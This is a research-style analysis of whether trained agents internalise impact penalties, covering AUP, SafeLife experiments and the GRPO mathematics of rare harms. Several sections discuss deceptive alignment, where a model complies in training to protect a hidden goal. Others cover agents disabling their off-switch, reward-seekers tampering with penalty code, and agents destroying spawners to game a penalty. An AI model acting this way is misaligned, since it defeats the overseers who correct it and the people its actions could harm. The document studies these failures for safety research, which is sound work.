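Several of these assumptions are doubtful for an agent trained on an impact penalty. Turner, for example, denies that a reward automatically becomes a trained agent's goal. The ban on negative rewards also matters a great deal, because impact penalties and per-step penalties are negative. Suppose shutdown has a reward of −2 and each moment in the kitchen −1. Staying in the kitchen totals −8.1, so the robot shuts down. Swapping the two rewards changes the total for staying to −16.2 and the reward for shutdown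 to −1, so the robot still shuts down. The proof therefore does not cover goals that give negative reward for continuing to run.

A robot in a new house can usually still reach some familiar situations. If it can return to a hallway that looks and works like one from training, what it learned about hallways may still limit which goals are compatible with its training.

The theorem concerns shutdown, not vases, but it is relevant to AUP because AUP is meant to discourage an agent from disabling its off-switch. A trained network encountered the penalty only in the states it visited, so the goals compatible with its training can assign almost any value to the others. Thorstad observes that this and similar results show that agents avoid shutdown or keep options open, which is a weaker claim than that they seek power. But an agent that resists shutdown would already be a failure for someone relying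 on an impact penalty.

His objection about designers is more damaging here. He argues that theorems in this area assume little about the people who build the agents, whereas we want to know what will happen given the choices those people make. Krakovna and Kramar partly answer this objection by counting only goals that fit the training. But they treat a bizarre goal in that set as just as likely as a sensible one, regardless of the network and learning algorithm the designers used.

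### From possible to likely

The vase calculation and the general proofs establish that a robot can earn the best possible score in training and still do damage elsewhere. Showing that this is likely requires a further premise about which of the fitting policies training tends to produce, a tendency researchers call inductive bias. Abdel Sadek and colleagues say that they characterise the possibility of goal misgeneralisation and do not model inductive bias. Krakovna and Kramar do supply a premise, but only by assuming that training does not favour any goal in the set.

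Belrose and Pope criticise this kind of premise in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, which responds to the argument that AI systems will probably scheme against their developers because more goals are compatible with scheming than with not scheming. They give a parallel argument about a network that learns to add numbers of up to four digits. There are 100 million pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, and the network trained on 992 problems. The number of functions that get all 992 right is 19,999 to the power of 99,999,008, and almost none of these gets even half of the other problems right. The network nevertheless generalises to new problems, although counting these functions would lead us to expect it to fail.

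Belrose and Pope cite work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues showing that image classifiers can represent functions that fit the training data but fail on new examples. Goldstein's team rewarded networks for doing so, and obtained some that were almost perfect on the training data but no better than chance on a test set. These networks had weights close to those that ordinary training finds, yet ordinary training produced a network with 98.5% test accuracy. Training was therefore strongly biased towards some solutions over others that fitted the training data equally well.

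The chance of failure we get by counting policies also depends on how we divide them up, even though the robot's training is the same in every case. Two of the three policies in the vase example break the blue vase, which might suggest a two-thirds chance of failure. If we group those two proxies together as "learned a proxy", the chance becomes one half. If we instead separate avoiding red vases from avoiding all red things, it becomes three quarters.

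Turner makes a similar criticism in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*. One reply was that the people associated with counting arguments, including Hubinger, do not endorse counting functions. A better version would count settings of the weights, because a policy that many settings produce is plausibly easier for training to find. Turner agrees that this would be far more appropriate, but nobody yet understands large networks well enough to apply it to questions like whether a robot will learn impact or redness.

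The addition network's success is weaker evidence about penalties than it may appear, because the network passed only a held-out test. The robots that avoid red things and stay on the carpet would pass one too, since each has learned a real regularity of the training rooms. A preference for real regularities therefore makes memorising less likely, but it doesn't make an agent more likely to learn impact than a proxy. Belrose and Pope also mention findings by John Miller and colleagues that training performance predicts test performance well even when the test data look fairly different. This is some reason for optimism about ordinary changes of setting, but not about changes after which a proxy no longer matches impact.

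Arguments from simplicity also have difficulties. Belrose and Pope point out that the length of a description depends on the language used, and that it is not clear which notion of simplicity applies to training. They prefer to start from biases that researchers have observed, such as a preference for functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change a little. They think this bias counts against scheming, which would require a model to change its behaviour sharply in response to subtle cues. For an impact penalty, the same bias could favour a proxy such as the amount of red in the image. Moving a vase by two centimetres hardly changes that amount, but it can decide whether the robot's elbow knocks the vase over.

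Another reply is that proxies are harmless if the cases that expose them never come up. Belrose and Pope discuss an old puzzle about whether a frog snaps at flies or at small black dots. In their view, the answer made no difference to evolution, because frogs only had to behave well in the situations they were likely to meet. Similarly, an owner whose vases are all red and off the carpet has no reason to care which of the three policies the robot learned.

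This reply is less reassuring for an impact penalty than for most rewards, because the penalty is meant to prevent damage that the designers did not foresee. They are unlikely to have built practice rooms in which the robot could cause such damage. A simulator that generates rooms at random from a large stock of objects will make some of it possible anyway. For the rest, whether the robot is careful depends on how it generalises from the damage it could cause in the practice rooms, and the theory gives no probability for that.

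## Theory: how training passes a penalty on, and when no signal arrives

Counting the policies that fit a penalised reward leaves out how training arrives at one of them. Training makes many small changes to the weights, and each change depends on what the robot did in an attempt and how that attempt scored. A penalty can make a robot careful through these changes, but some harms, including the gravest, may never lead to a change.

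### What one penalty does

Developers commonly train language-model agents with methods called policy gradients. RLHF Book's *Lecture 3* gives the basic update as

Δθ ∝ Ψ · ∇θ log π(a | s)

Here θ stands for the weights, and π(a | s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in situation s. Moving the weights along the gradient, ∇θ log π(a | s), makes that action more likely in that situation. Ψ (psi) is a single number that scores the result. The update makes the action more likely if Ψ is positive and less likely if it is negative. An impact penalty affects the update only by lowering Ψ.

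Suppose the household robot stands in a doorway with a vase ahead. It walks through the vase with probability 60%, goes round it with probability 30% and waits with probability 10%. This time it walks through the vase, and the penalty brings Ψ to −1. In the simplest kind of policy, each action has an adjustable score, and its probability is proportional to e raised to that score. With a step size of 0.5, the update lowers the score for walking through the vase by 0.2 and raises the scores for going round and waiting by 0.15 and 0.05. In that doorway, the probability of walking through the vase falls to 52%, while the probabilities of going round and waiting rise to 37% and 11%.

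Most of the lost probability went to the detour because the robot was already more likely to take it than to wait. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, derived the same pattern for language models. They also trained models on mathematics problems by penalising wrong answers without rewarding right ones. One model reached 94.0% accuracy on a standard test, about the same as with ordinary training on both right and wrong answers. The penalties had moved probability to other answers that the model was already fairly likely to give, and many of those were right. A penalty on side effects should likewise work well when many of the agent's likely alternatives avoid side effects. If the robot's second choice is to kick the vase aside, the first penalties will make kicking more likely, until the robot kicks the vase and is penalised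 for that too.

In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used method, the model attempts the same task several times, and Ψ is negative for attempts that earn less than the group's average. Here Ψ is the attempt's advantage, which is its reward minus that average, usually divided by the group's standard deviation. In the earlier example, the route through the vase earned 0.42 and the route around it earned 0.88. If half the group takes each route, the average is 0.65 and the advantages before division are −0.23 and +0.23. Had the penalty been 0.02 instead of 0.5, breaking the vase would have earned 0.90, and training would have made it more likely even though the robot incurred the penalty every time.

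If the reward comes only at the end, every step of an attempt gets the same advantage, so harmless steps before a breakage are penalised along with the step that caused it. This need not matter on average. In *Rethinking Reward Miscalibration of GRPO in Agentic RL*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) calculate that if a model takes an action with probability q, and the action adds r to the chance of failure, the expected push on that action is −rq(1 − q). This is negative for any risky action that the model sometimes but not always takes.

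The same weights produce the robot's behaviour in every situation, so training it in one situation can change what it does in others. In ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, Liu and colleagues updated a model on one action, and the probabilities of actions in similar situations shifted. A penalty for breaking a vase could make the robot careful around an ornament in this way. But rewarding a good action can strengthen a bad one that resembles it. In their training runs, the probability of some pointless repetitions rose, even though these were more common in failed attempts than in successful ones.

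They represent this leakage as a constant push c in favour of the bad action. If r is 0.2 and c is 0.03, the two pushes balance when q(1 − q) is 0.15, which means the bad action's probability q is about 18% or 82%. If q starts below 82%, it settles at 18% rather than falling to zero, and if it starts above 82%, it rises towards 100%. Liu and colleagues expect the leakage to fade once the good actions are nearly certain.

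### Reward as a cause of habits

Alex Turner, who had helped devise AUP, later concluded from updates like these that reward in general strengthens the computations that led to it. In his view, the trained agent acts on those computations, and training does not make reward its goal. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* discusses one of his examples, a network with a circuit that makes it reach for rubbish whenever rubbish is in view. Rewarding the network for picking up rubbish strengthens that circuit, even though the circuit does not refer to reward.

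If Turner is right, a robot can behave well without having low impact as a goal, as long as it has a habit of slowing down and steering wide near fragile things. Such a habit might even be safer than a goal of keeping the penalty low, because a robot with that goal could tamper with the code that computes the penalty. Turner's account also somewhat weakens Hubinger's argument that a penalty does little for a model that doesn't pursue the loss. On Turner's account, hardly any model trained this way pursues its loss, and a penalty can still do good through the habits it trains.

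However, these habits may not match the formula, because the update receives only the size of the penalty. Suppose AUP and a fixed penalty for touching vases gave the same penalties throughout training. If the random choices were also the same, the two would produce exactly the same network, so whatever AUP would have penalised in other situations could not affect it.

The best reply to Turner is that reward does strengthen computations, but some more than others. A habit of steering round vases earns reward only in rooms with vases, while working out what the grader rewards or penalises, and acting on that, can earn reward in every task. Training on many tasks might therefore strengthen this general strategy more than any local habit, and produce a model that does seek reward.

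*Physics of RL*, a mathematical toy model of this process, divides a model's attempts into those in which it reasons about how to get reward and those in which it relies on task-specific skills. If the first kind gets more reward at the start and transfers better between tasks, reward-seeking comes to dominate once training includes enough different tasks. The rarer such reasoning is at the start, the more tasks this takes. The result follows largely from these assumptions, and nobody has measured the relevant quantities in a real training run. But the paper does mention training runs in which reasoning about reward emerged without anyone intending it.

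Turner restricts his claim to policy gradients without planning. He has since conceded that he did not appreciate how much pretraining on text could give a model thoughts about reward, which later training could strengthen. In an answer to *When is reward ever the optimization target?*, Seth Herd argues that capable agents will plan with a model of the world, and that planners will probably optimise for reward. People seem to count against this, since they plan yet often sacrifice pleasure for things they care about. Herd replies that people do pursue reward but do it badly. The same thread also contains the objection that Turner's claim fails even for policy gradients, because training can produce a network that runs its own learning procedure.

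A reward-seeker would be a poor result for someone relying on a penalty, because it would be careful only if it expected to be penalised. But *The behavioral selection model* suggests that such a model might keep behaving well after training if it could not rule out that it was still in training. It also points out that current models are far from maximising reward. Many probably finish training without learning tricks that would have earned them more reward, because they never tried them. Similarly, a harmful action that a model never tries during training is never penalised.

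### When every attempt scores the same

If every attempt in a group has the same reward, every advantage is zero and the weights do not change. Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, use this fact to explain when an extra term in the reward can teach a model anything. For a penalised reward R − λd, the spread within a group is

Var(R − λd) = Var(R) + λ²Var(d) − 2λCov(R, d)

where Var measures how much a quantity differs between the group's attempts and Cov measures how far task reward and impact rise and fall together. If all the attempts have the same impact, the last two terms are zero. The group may still teach the model something about the task, but it teaches nothing about the penalty, however large λ is.

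Now let each attempt either commit a certain violation or not, and let p be the probability that it does. In a group of G independent attempts, the chance that all are clean is (1 − p)ᴳ and the chance that all commit the violation is pᴳ. The probability that the group contains some of each is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ᴳ − pᴳ

*Where Groups Split* (2026) derives the same formula for right and wrong answers. Groups of eight are common. Zhu and colleagues used them for mathematics, and *PATS* (2026) used them for household and online-shopping tasks. With G at 8, the formula gives:

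| Chance of a violation per attempt | Groups with a difference to learn from | Number of such groups in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 94% | 9,423 |
| 10% | 57% | 5,695 |
| 1% | 7.7% | 773 |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 80 |
| 0.0001% | 0.0008% | 0.08 |

When the violation rate is below about 8.3%, most groups of eight attempts contain no violations, so there is no difference in penalty to learn from. Violations that happen nearly every time are just as hard to learn from, because the attempts again rarely differ. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) describes the same problem with rare successes. Its example is a model that solved only 2% of its problems, so about 85% of its groups would produce no update. To get past this stage, Li and Shi first show their agents a few demonstrations of compliant behaviour.

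For rare violations, the chance that a group contains a difference is close to G × p. Doubling the group size doubles that chance, but if the total number of attempts stays the same, the model commits no more violations than before. In the last row of the table, 10,000 groups contain 80,000 attempts, and the chance that any of those attempts includes the violation is about 8%. If none does, the penalty is never applied during training.

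The signal also weakens as the penalised action becomes rarer. In Liu and colleagues' formula, the push against a rare action is roughly proportional to its probability q. In the simple policy from the doorway example, a given push also changes a small probability less than a large one, so q falls at a rate proportional to q². Reducing a violation's probability from 1% to 0.1% therefore takes about nine times as much training as it took to reach 1%. Generalisation from other situations may speed this up or work against it.

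Li and Shi argue that a penalty reliably produces differences within a group of attempts, because early in training some attempts make a bad move and others don't. This is plausible for common faults, such as calling a customer repeatedly, and their agents did learn to avoid most violations of this kind. It is much less plausible for actions such as deleting the owner's only backups or disabling the agent's own off-switch, because an ordinary model may do these so rarely that no training run includes an example.

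The formula applies to each task separately, so a harm that is rare overall can still produce a signal if it is common in one task. Suppose one training room in 1,000 has an exposed power cable, and the robot pulls on it half the time. This happens in only 0.05% of attempts across all rooms, but in that room more than 99% of groups will include both attempts that pull the cable and attempts that don't. Developers can also add more cables to the simulator. Harms produce little or no signal if they are rare in every training task, yet they may become likely elsewhere, perhaps because the robot never had the opportunity to cause them in training or did not yet know how.

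For these harms, the robot's restraint has to come from generalisation. Penalties for small damage might make it cautious about large damage too, if the network represents the two in similar ways. An early penalty can also have a lasting benefit. *The behavioral selection model* describes an AI that is penalised a few times for a crude form of cheating and never tries a subtler form that would have earned more reward. However, a penalty for breaking vases could equally produce a habit that applies only to vases and not to backups.

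### Common risks and rare accidents

An action can also be common while the harm it causes is rare. A robot that never looks behind it when it steps back will usually hit nothing. In *TAP*, Dong, Shi and colleagues (2026) built 1,295 office-like tasks in which an agent could act at once or first check that it was safe. Checking slightly reduced the agent's reward. In about 12% of episodes, a hidden hazard made acting at once likely to cause irreversible damage.

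Three open models trained with GRPO all became less safe. Qwen3-8B caused harm in 91.6% of the hazardous episodes before training and 99.7% after it. Multiplying the penalties by four lowered the rate after training only to 98.6%, and multiplying them by eight lowered it to 94.3%, still higher than before training.

Part of the explanation is the division by the standard deviation. Suppose one attempt in a group of G incurs a penalty L and the others score zero. The average is −L/G and the standard deviation is L√(G − 1)/G, so the advantage of the harmful attempt is

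(−L + L/G) ÷ (L√(G − 1)/G) = −√(G − 1)

L has cancelled. In a group of eight, the advantage is about −2.65 whether the penalty is 5 or 5,000.

The groups in which nothing goes wrong matter even more. Suppose four attempts in a group of eight check first, at a cost of 0.1, while the other four act at once, each with a 10% chance of causing harm. In 66% of such groups no harm occurs. The rewards then differ only by the cost of checking, which the division turns into an advantage of −1 for checking and +1 for acting at once. In a group with one harmful attempt, even an enormous penalty gives the four that acted at once an average advantage of only −0.38. Over all groups, the average advantage of acting at once is about +0.5, so training discourages checking. Without the division, training would favour checking for any penalty above 1.

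Designers can remedy this fault by leaving out the division, or by normalising the penalty separately from the task reward, as Li and Shi do. Dong and colleagues keep the division but give the worst attempts in each group far more weight, which lowered harm for Qwen3-8B to 66.5%. These changes make better use of the accidents that occur in training, but provide no signal about those that don't.

### Compliance that avoids the penalty

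A violation may also never occur in training because the model avoids it whenever it expects a penalty. This happens in deceptive alignment, where a model complies in training to protect some other goal. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that will run five times on a small grid, with the first two runs in training. The designers want it to go to corner A, but its own goal is to reach corner B as often as possible. If it goes to B in training, the designers' algorithm changes its goal to A, so it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in both training runs, it can reach B in the other three.

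An objective can enter a model in two ways. Training can build it into the model's own goals, or the model can learn about it as a fact about its surroundings, as an employee knows the company's rules. Both kinds of model can comply perfectly in training. A deceptively aligned robot knows what the penalty measures and avoids the penalty for as long as that serves its goal. While it does, p is zero in the formula for groups, so the penalty provides no training signal. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* argues more generally that very similar behaviour in training can lead to vastly different outcomes in use, depending on what motivated it.

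The camera robot doesn't need such a strategy, because its carefulness could be a simple habit that the green light triggers. A deceptive model could use any clue about whether a penalty was coming, so testers would have to remove every clue, not just the light.

Hubinger and colleagues give three conditions for deceptive alignment:

1. The model has a goal that extends beyond the next change to its weights.
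2. It understands that training is selecting it for a particular objective, and has some idea of what that objective is.
3. It expects the threat of modification to end, either because training stops or because of something it does itself.

A model that fails the first condition has no reason to protect its goal from later changes, and one that fails the second sees no reason to sacrifice anything now. The third condition depends on what the model expects, so continuing to train it while it is in use would not be a complete safeguard if it wrongly believed that training was over.

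A model that misjudges when it is safe to misbehave will still incur penalties. These could move its goal closer to the intended one, but they could also make it better at judging when to comply, since either change would reduce future penalties. Hubinger and colleagues argue that once the model complies throughout training, its goal barely influences its behaviour there, so there is little pressure to change it.

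In a later talk, *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger argued that deceptive alignment was the default outcome. One argument for this view is that almost any long-term goal gives a model a reason to comply in training. Belrose and Pope reject this kind of counting argument.

Wheaton, in *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*, questions whether the conditions for deception will be met. A deceptive model must have long-term goals, understand the training objective and be aware of its own situation, and much depends on the order in which these develop. Wheaton thinks that pretrained language models are unlikely to have long-term goals but will already understand much of what their developers want. If so, training could direct them towards the intended objective before they have any other goal to protect. This argument is more convincing for a rule such as "do not damage things"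 than for the exact AUP formula. Hubinger and colleagues also think long-term goals are most likely where tasks reward planning across episodes, so training on long tasks could change the order.

Another objection is that deception takes extra reasoning. A deceptive model has to work out that complying now will help its goal later, whereas a model that simply seeks reward can skip that step and earn just as much. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* gives this as one reason to consider reward-seeking a natural hypothesis. A deceptive model also has to recognise whether it is in training, and if it often gets this wrong, training may remove the deceptive behaviour. That will become less likely as models get better at recognising tests, and some already show signs of improving.

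*The behavioral selection model* also questions whether a hidden goal would survive. If a model only ever pursues reward during training, the parts of the network that represent its other goal may degrade from disuse, leaving a model that seeks only reward. Hubinger and colleagues also start from the premise that the goal doesn't influence behaviour, but they conclude that it would stay fixed. The outcome depends on whether training tends to remove unused goals, for instance by favouring simpler networks or by using the same weights for other tasks.

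## Experiments with impact penalties in small simulated worlds

Only a handful of experiments, mostly between 2018 and 2022, have trained agents on impact penalties in the strict sense. All of them use grid worlds, in which an agent moves from square to square. Researchers ran them mainly to compare penalty formulas, so we have to judge from the details how much we can learn from them about internalising a penalty. The details that matter are which levels the agents trained in, which levels they were scored in, and whether the penalty still applied during scoring.

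### Five small levels

In 2019, Turner and colleagues tested AUP on five tiny levels, each built around one way of going wrong:

- Options: the shortest path to the goal wedges a crate into a corner for good.
- Damage: the shortest path runs into a person who is pacing back and forth.
- Correction: an off-switch shuts the agent down after two steps unless the agent disables it.
- Offset: the agent earns its reward by rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, and should not put it back afterwards.
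- Interference: a pallet is on its way to a person, and the agent should not stop it.

The agent received a reward of 1 for completing the task. If it caused the side effect, the experimenters took 2 off a performance score that the agent never saw. An ordinary learner with no penalty failed the first three levels. The full AUP agent, a planner that computes the penalty as it acts, passed all five.

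Model-free AUP, the version trained on the penalty, passed four levels and failed Correction because of a fault in the penalty formula. Suppose the only auxiliary goal gives 1 point for every step the agent is running, with a discount factor of 0.996. The agent can collect 250 points if it disables its off-switch now, or 249 if it waits one step and then disables it. The penalty is the difference of 1 divided by 249, or about 0.004, while reaching the goal earns a reward of 1. The planner compares longer stretches of time. If it disables the switch and then waits, it is still running at the end, but if it only waits, it has been shut down, so the difference is about 250. The trained agent that disabled its switch had therefore learned its penalised reward well.

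The formula also penalises the agent for reaching the goal. Doing so ends the episode and any chance of collecting auxiliary reward, so the scaled penalty is exactly 1 and the agent receives a net reward of 1 − λ, which is 0.33 at the default λ of 0.67. If λ is above 1, the agent never finishes.

Krakovna and colleagues trained similar agents on relative reachability and several other penalties. For each penalty in each level, they tried eight weights between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one with the best average performance over the last 100 episodes. This compares the penalties fairly at their best, but a designer could not tune a weight this way for a room nobody has seen yet.

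In both studies the trained agents relied on a table for a single level, so the results show only that agents can learn to keep a penalty low on the level they were trained on.

### SafeLife and a penalty on change

In *SafeLife 1.0*, Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) set out to provide a harder test because they thought agents might achieve "safety by overfitting" on small hand-made levels. A program generates SafeLife's levels, which follow the rules of Conway's Game of Life. Each cell of a grid is alive or dead. A dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes to life, and a live cell with fewer than two or more than three dies. Under these rules, a small disturbance can spread a long way.

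The agent can move and can add or remove live cells next to it. It earns 1 point for each red cell it removes, 3 for each live cell it creates in a blue square, and 1 for reaching the exit. Green patterns earn it nothing, but many are fragile and close to where it works. Some levels also contain spawners, which keep producing yellow cells at random.

To score side effects, Wainwright and Eckersley record 1,000 successive states of a copy of the level running without the agent, and another 1,000 after the agent has finished. They need many states because a level with spawners has no single outcome to compare with. They then measure the earth mover's distance between the average green patterns in the two sets, which is the least work needed to rearrange one pattern into the other. Shifting a cell by one square adds about 0.2 to the score, shifting it by five adds about 0.76, and destroying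 it adds 1. They use this score only for testing, because an agent trained on it would only be learning to do well on the test.

In training they used a much simpler penalty, which charged the agent λ for every cell that differed from its starting state, apart from the agent's own square and its goals. The agents were neural networks trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common policy-gradient method. Each then played 100 fixed benchmark levels ten times. The table gives some of the averages, with task and damage both measured as shares of the maximum:

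| Levels | λ | Task done | Steps | Green damage | Yellow damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creation, still | 0 | 0.48 | 499 | 0.35 | – |
| | 1 | 0.42 | 773 | 0.21 | – |
| | 2 | 0.27 | 978 | 0.13 | – |
| Removal, still | 0 | 0.76 | 69 | 0.27 | – |
| | 1 | 0.70 | 153 | 0.19 | – |
| | 2 | 0.53 | 562 | 0.10 | – |
| Removal, with spawners | 0 | 0.76 | 131 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| | 0.5 | 0.70 | 988 | 0.23 | 0.91 |
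| | 1.5 | 0.01 | 1,001 | 0.01 | 0.11 |

Dividing damage by the amount of task done helps to separate careful agents from idle ones. In the still creation levels, a penalty of 1 reduced green damage per unit of task from 0.73 to 0.50, so the agent had learned to work more carefully. Doubling the penalty reduced the ratio only to 0.48, so nearly all of the further fall in damage came from doing less of the task. In the removal levels the ratio kept falling, from 0.36 to 0.27 to 0.19. Wainwright and Eckersley's results for the still levels come from one trained agent per setting, so another training run might give somewhat different figures.

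With spawners, the penalty backfired. Each new yellow cell counts as a departure from the starting state, so the agent lowered its penalty by destroying the spawners. This is again a fault of the formula. But the random penalties also obscured the task reward, which made the task harder to learn. In a third kind of level, where the agent only had to reach the exit, a λ of just 0.1 cut the success rate from 64% to 6.7% without reducing the damage.

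The benchmark used held-out levels from the same kind of generator as the training levels. The networks played without computing any penalty, but this did not affect their behaviour because their weights were fixed.

In SafeLife's still levels, the neutral patterns that the agent was supposed to leave alone were green in both training and the benchmark, so an agent that had learned to avoid green cells could score as well as one that had learned to leave things unchanged. Recolouring these patterns in the test levels could show which of the two an agent had learned.

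### AUP in SafeLife

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, brought AUP to SafeLife. Their earlier levels had dozens of states, whereas a SafeLife level has billions. Learning to pursue a random goal over that many states would take far too much practice, so they let the agent's own observations supply an auxiliary goal, in three stages:

1. For 100,000 steps, the agent acts at random. The images it collects train an encoder, a network that compresses each image into a single number.
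2. That number becomes the auxiliary reward. For the next million steps, another network learns how much of it the agent could collect after each possible action.
3. The designers freeze this network and use it to compute the AUP penalty. For the last 3.9 million steps, a new agent trains on the penalised reward while λ rises from 0.001 to 0.1.

Nobody chose what the number should mean, and nothing in it refers to green cells. The table compares the resulting agents with PPO agents trained on the task reward alone:

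| Task | Task reward | Side effects, as a share of the unpenalised agent's |
|---|---|---|
| Creation, easy | higher | 28% |
| Removal, easy | about equal | about 75% |
| Creation, more green cells | lower | 63% |
| Creation, with spawners | 111% of the unpenalised agent's | 39% |

Turner and colleagues also trained agents on a plain penalty for changing cells, much like the one in the first SafeLife paper. These agents did less damage than the AUP agents in the easy removal task and in the creation task with more green cells, but they earned less reward. In levels with spawners, which change by themselves, they usually earned no reward, so AUP's advantage is clearest there.

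The AUP agents often matched or beat the unpenalised ones on the task, which is surprising for agents trained with a penalty. Turner and colleagues suspect that the penalty also gave the agents useful hints about the task. An agent that finishes sooner has less time to do damage, so speed may explain some of the fall in side effects. In levels with spawners, the AUP agents took 67% as many steps as the unpenalised ones. If damage grew in proportion to time, their speed would account for about half of the reduction. Speed cannot be the whole explanation, however, because in the levels with more green cells the AUP agents did less damage even though they took about 780 steps, compared with 472 for the unpenalised agents.

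These scores come from the levels where the agents had trained, eight for each agent. In the published NeurIPS reviews of *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), one reviewer asked whether the levels were held out and called it crucial to specify this, though either answer would be acceptable. That was a reasonable view of a paper about whether AUP could scale up at all, but the main results don't show whether the agents would still avoid side effects on levels they hadn't trained on, which matters for the question of internalising.

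In a second set of runs on the easy creation task, Turner and colleagues trained agents on 8, 16 or 32 levels, and in one setting generated a new level for every episode. Agents in that setting were always playing levels they had never seen, so their scores over the last 100 episodes amount to a held-out test, although they were still being trained with the penalty. Even the worst AUP configuration did less damage than the unpenalised agent. This is the study's best evidence that the effect of the penalty reached beyond particular levels.

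But side effects tended to rise with the number of levels. The submitted version of the paper apparently attributed this to PPO generalising poorly. A NeurIPS reviewer doubted this, because the unpenalised PPO agents showed no significant rise in side effects or fall in reward. The final version suggests instead that a single number cannot encode many levels properly, which would make the auxiliary reward noisier and the penalty less meaningful. If so, the problem was the penalty itself rather than the agents' ability to learn from it.

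The size of the benefit is also uncertain. On the easy creation task with the default settings, the penalised agent's side effects were 28% of the unpenalised agent's in the main comparison and just over half in the second set of runs. The two sets of runs used different levels, and data in the paper's appendix suggest that the results depend on which levels the generator produces.

Turner's online write-up of the SafeLife study now includes a note that applies his later view of reward to the study. The measurements are still valid, but the agents may have learned only a habit of leaving green patterns alone.

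### Errors in a learned penalty

In the gridworld study, Turner and colleagues proved that the learned penalty converges to the true one if the agent keeps exploring every action in every state. The agent can do this in a tiny level, where the learned values fit in a table. In SafeLife, the penalty depends on a neural network's estimates of what the agent could achieve, and those estimates contain errors.

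Random errors in the network's estimates add a penalty to any action other than waiting, rather than simply cancelling out. Suppose stepping sideways leaves the agent's auxiliary total unchanged at 10, but the network estimates 10.4 for stepping and 9.9 for waiting. The agent then incurs a penalty of 0.5 for a harmless step, while waiting still incurs none.

Estimation errors also blur the distinction between harmful and harmless actions that training is supposed to teach. Suppose a harmful action reduces the auxiliary total by 1, a harmless one leaves it unchanged, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation σ. The average penalty for the harmless action is then 2σ/√π, or about 1.13σ. If σ is 0.5, the average penalty is about 0.56 for the harmless action and 1.05 for the harmful one, so the difference between them falls from 1 to 0.49. In practice,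 the errors for two actions in the same state are probably correlated, which would make the problem milder.

Because the network is frozen, its mistakes stay the same throughout the last stage, so more practice won't average them out, and training can favour damage that the network doesn't detect. One of the NeurIPS reviewers raised this possibility, asking whether an agent trained for longer might "overfit" the single auxiliary reward and cause more side effects.

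The 2020 results are some evidence that estimation errors mattered. When Turner and colleagues let the encoder use more numbers, side effects usually increased, and their data show that the resulting auxiliary rewards were harder to learn. Using four or eight auxiliary goals also worked worse than using one, the opposite of the result in the small levels. Turner and colleagues had no firm explanation for this.

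This complicates the earlier test for telling a bad formula from a badly learned one. If a trained agent destroys a green pattern and the computed penalty is low, the AUP formula may still be sound, because the network that estimates the penalty may have been wrong about that pattern. Testers would need to estimate independently what the agent could still achieve, perhaps by training a new agent on the auxiliary goal from the damaged state.

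### Reusing a safety agent

Miret, Majumdar and Wainwright (2020), in *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)*, tried to make what an agent learns about side effects portable. They train two networks. A safety agent receives SafeLife's step-by-step side-effect signal as its only reward. A task agent learns the task, with an extra term in its loss:

loss = task loss + β · distance(task agent's action probabilities, safety agent's action probabilities)

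The task agent is thus penalised for choosing differently from the safety agent, and β sets the size of the penalty. In some runs, Miret and colleagues trained the two networks together. In others, they reused a safety agent from an earlier run on a different task without further training. For example, a safety agent trained on static removal levels guided a new task agent in creation levels that changed on their own.

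Miret and colleagues scored the task agents on 100 levels not used in training. Task agents with a reused safety agent did about as well as those trained in the ordinary way, with a penalty subtracted from the reward. In the changing removal levels they did better on the task, because the ordinary agent hardly did anything, though it had few side effects. Across settings, agents that did well on the task still often had high side effects, and those with low side effects often achieved little. The published results come from the settings that the researchers judged the best compromises.

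This is a held-out test of a task agent whose policy was trained with a substitute for the penalty. It is not an out-of-distribution test for that agent, which practises in the same kind of level it is later tested in. The safety agent had never met this kind of level, but it only supplies the new task agent's training signal and does not act in the test.

It is also unclear what the safety agent carried over to new tasks. It was rewarded only for low side effects, so in a still level it can get the best possible score by doing nothing. If it had learned only to do nothing, it would still make a new task agent more hesitant, and hesitancy transfers easily between tasks. Pulling a task agent towards the "do nothing" action by the same amount would show whether the safety agent had contributed anything more specific.

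The scores also make the agents look somewhat better than they are. During training, Miret and colleagues tested each task agent every 100,000 steps and kept the version that finished the 100 test levels fastest, then reported results on those same levels. This selection improves the speed scores more than the side-effect scores.

### Later penalties and the missing test

Later work has mostly proposed new formulas. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, reward the agent for remaining able to complete possible future tasks, since side effects reduce that ability. Griffin, Skalse and colleagues (2022), in *All's Well That Ends Well*, study penalties based on a distance between states and prove that the total penalty depends only on the agent's final impact. The starting-state penalty in SafeLife has a similar property if we ignore discounting.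 The agent loses λ when it changes a cell and regains λ when it restores it, so the total penalty for an episode is λ times the number of cells that differ from the starting state at the end. Such a penalty does not punish an agent for moving a crate and putting it back. Griffin and colleagues report that their penalties prevented side effects in several grid worlds while still letting the agent do its task. This is evidence about the formula, but it does not establish how a trained policy would behave in unfamiliar levels.

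The most recent experiment with an AUP-style penalty is in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (Tong, Lu and colleagues, 2025). The agent can smash vats that block its way, and in some levels a person is trapped in one. In the basic level, which has no person, 3.8% of vats survived when the agent trained on the task reward alone, and 99.5% survived when the penalty was added. With a person inside a vat, the penalised agent spared 99.7% of the vats and rescued the person in only 0.3% of episodes. It had learned the penalty almost perfectly, but the penalty was wrong for that level because rescuing the person required smashing the vat.

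Tong and colleagues therefore added a reward for helping others, which raised rescues to 99.8%. Their most complicated level was meant to show the agent taking a detour to spare a second vat as well. In that level, 51.9% of vats survived with both the penalty and the helping reward, and 56.1% survived with the helping reward alone, so the averages are not evidence that the penalty was still protecting vats. All these figures come from the last 100 training episodes, in the level where the agent trained.

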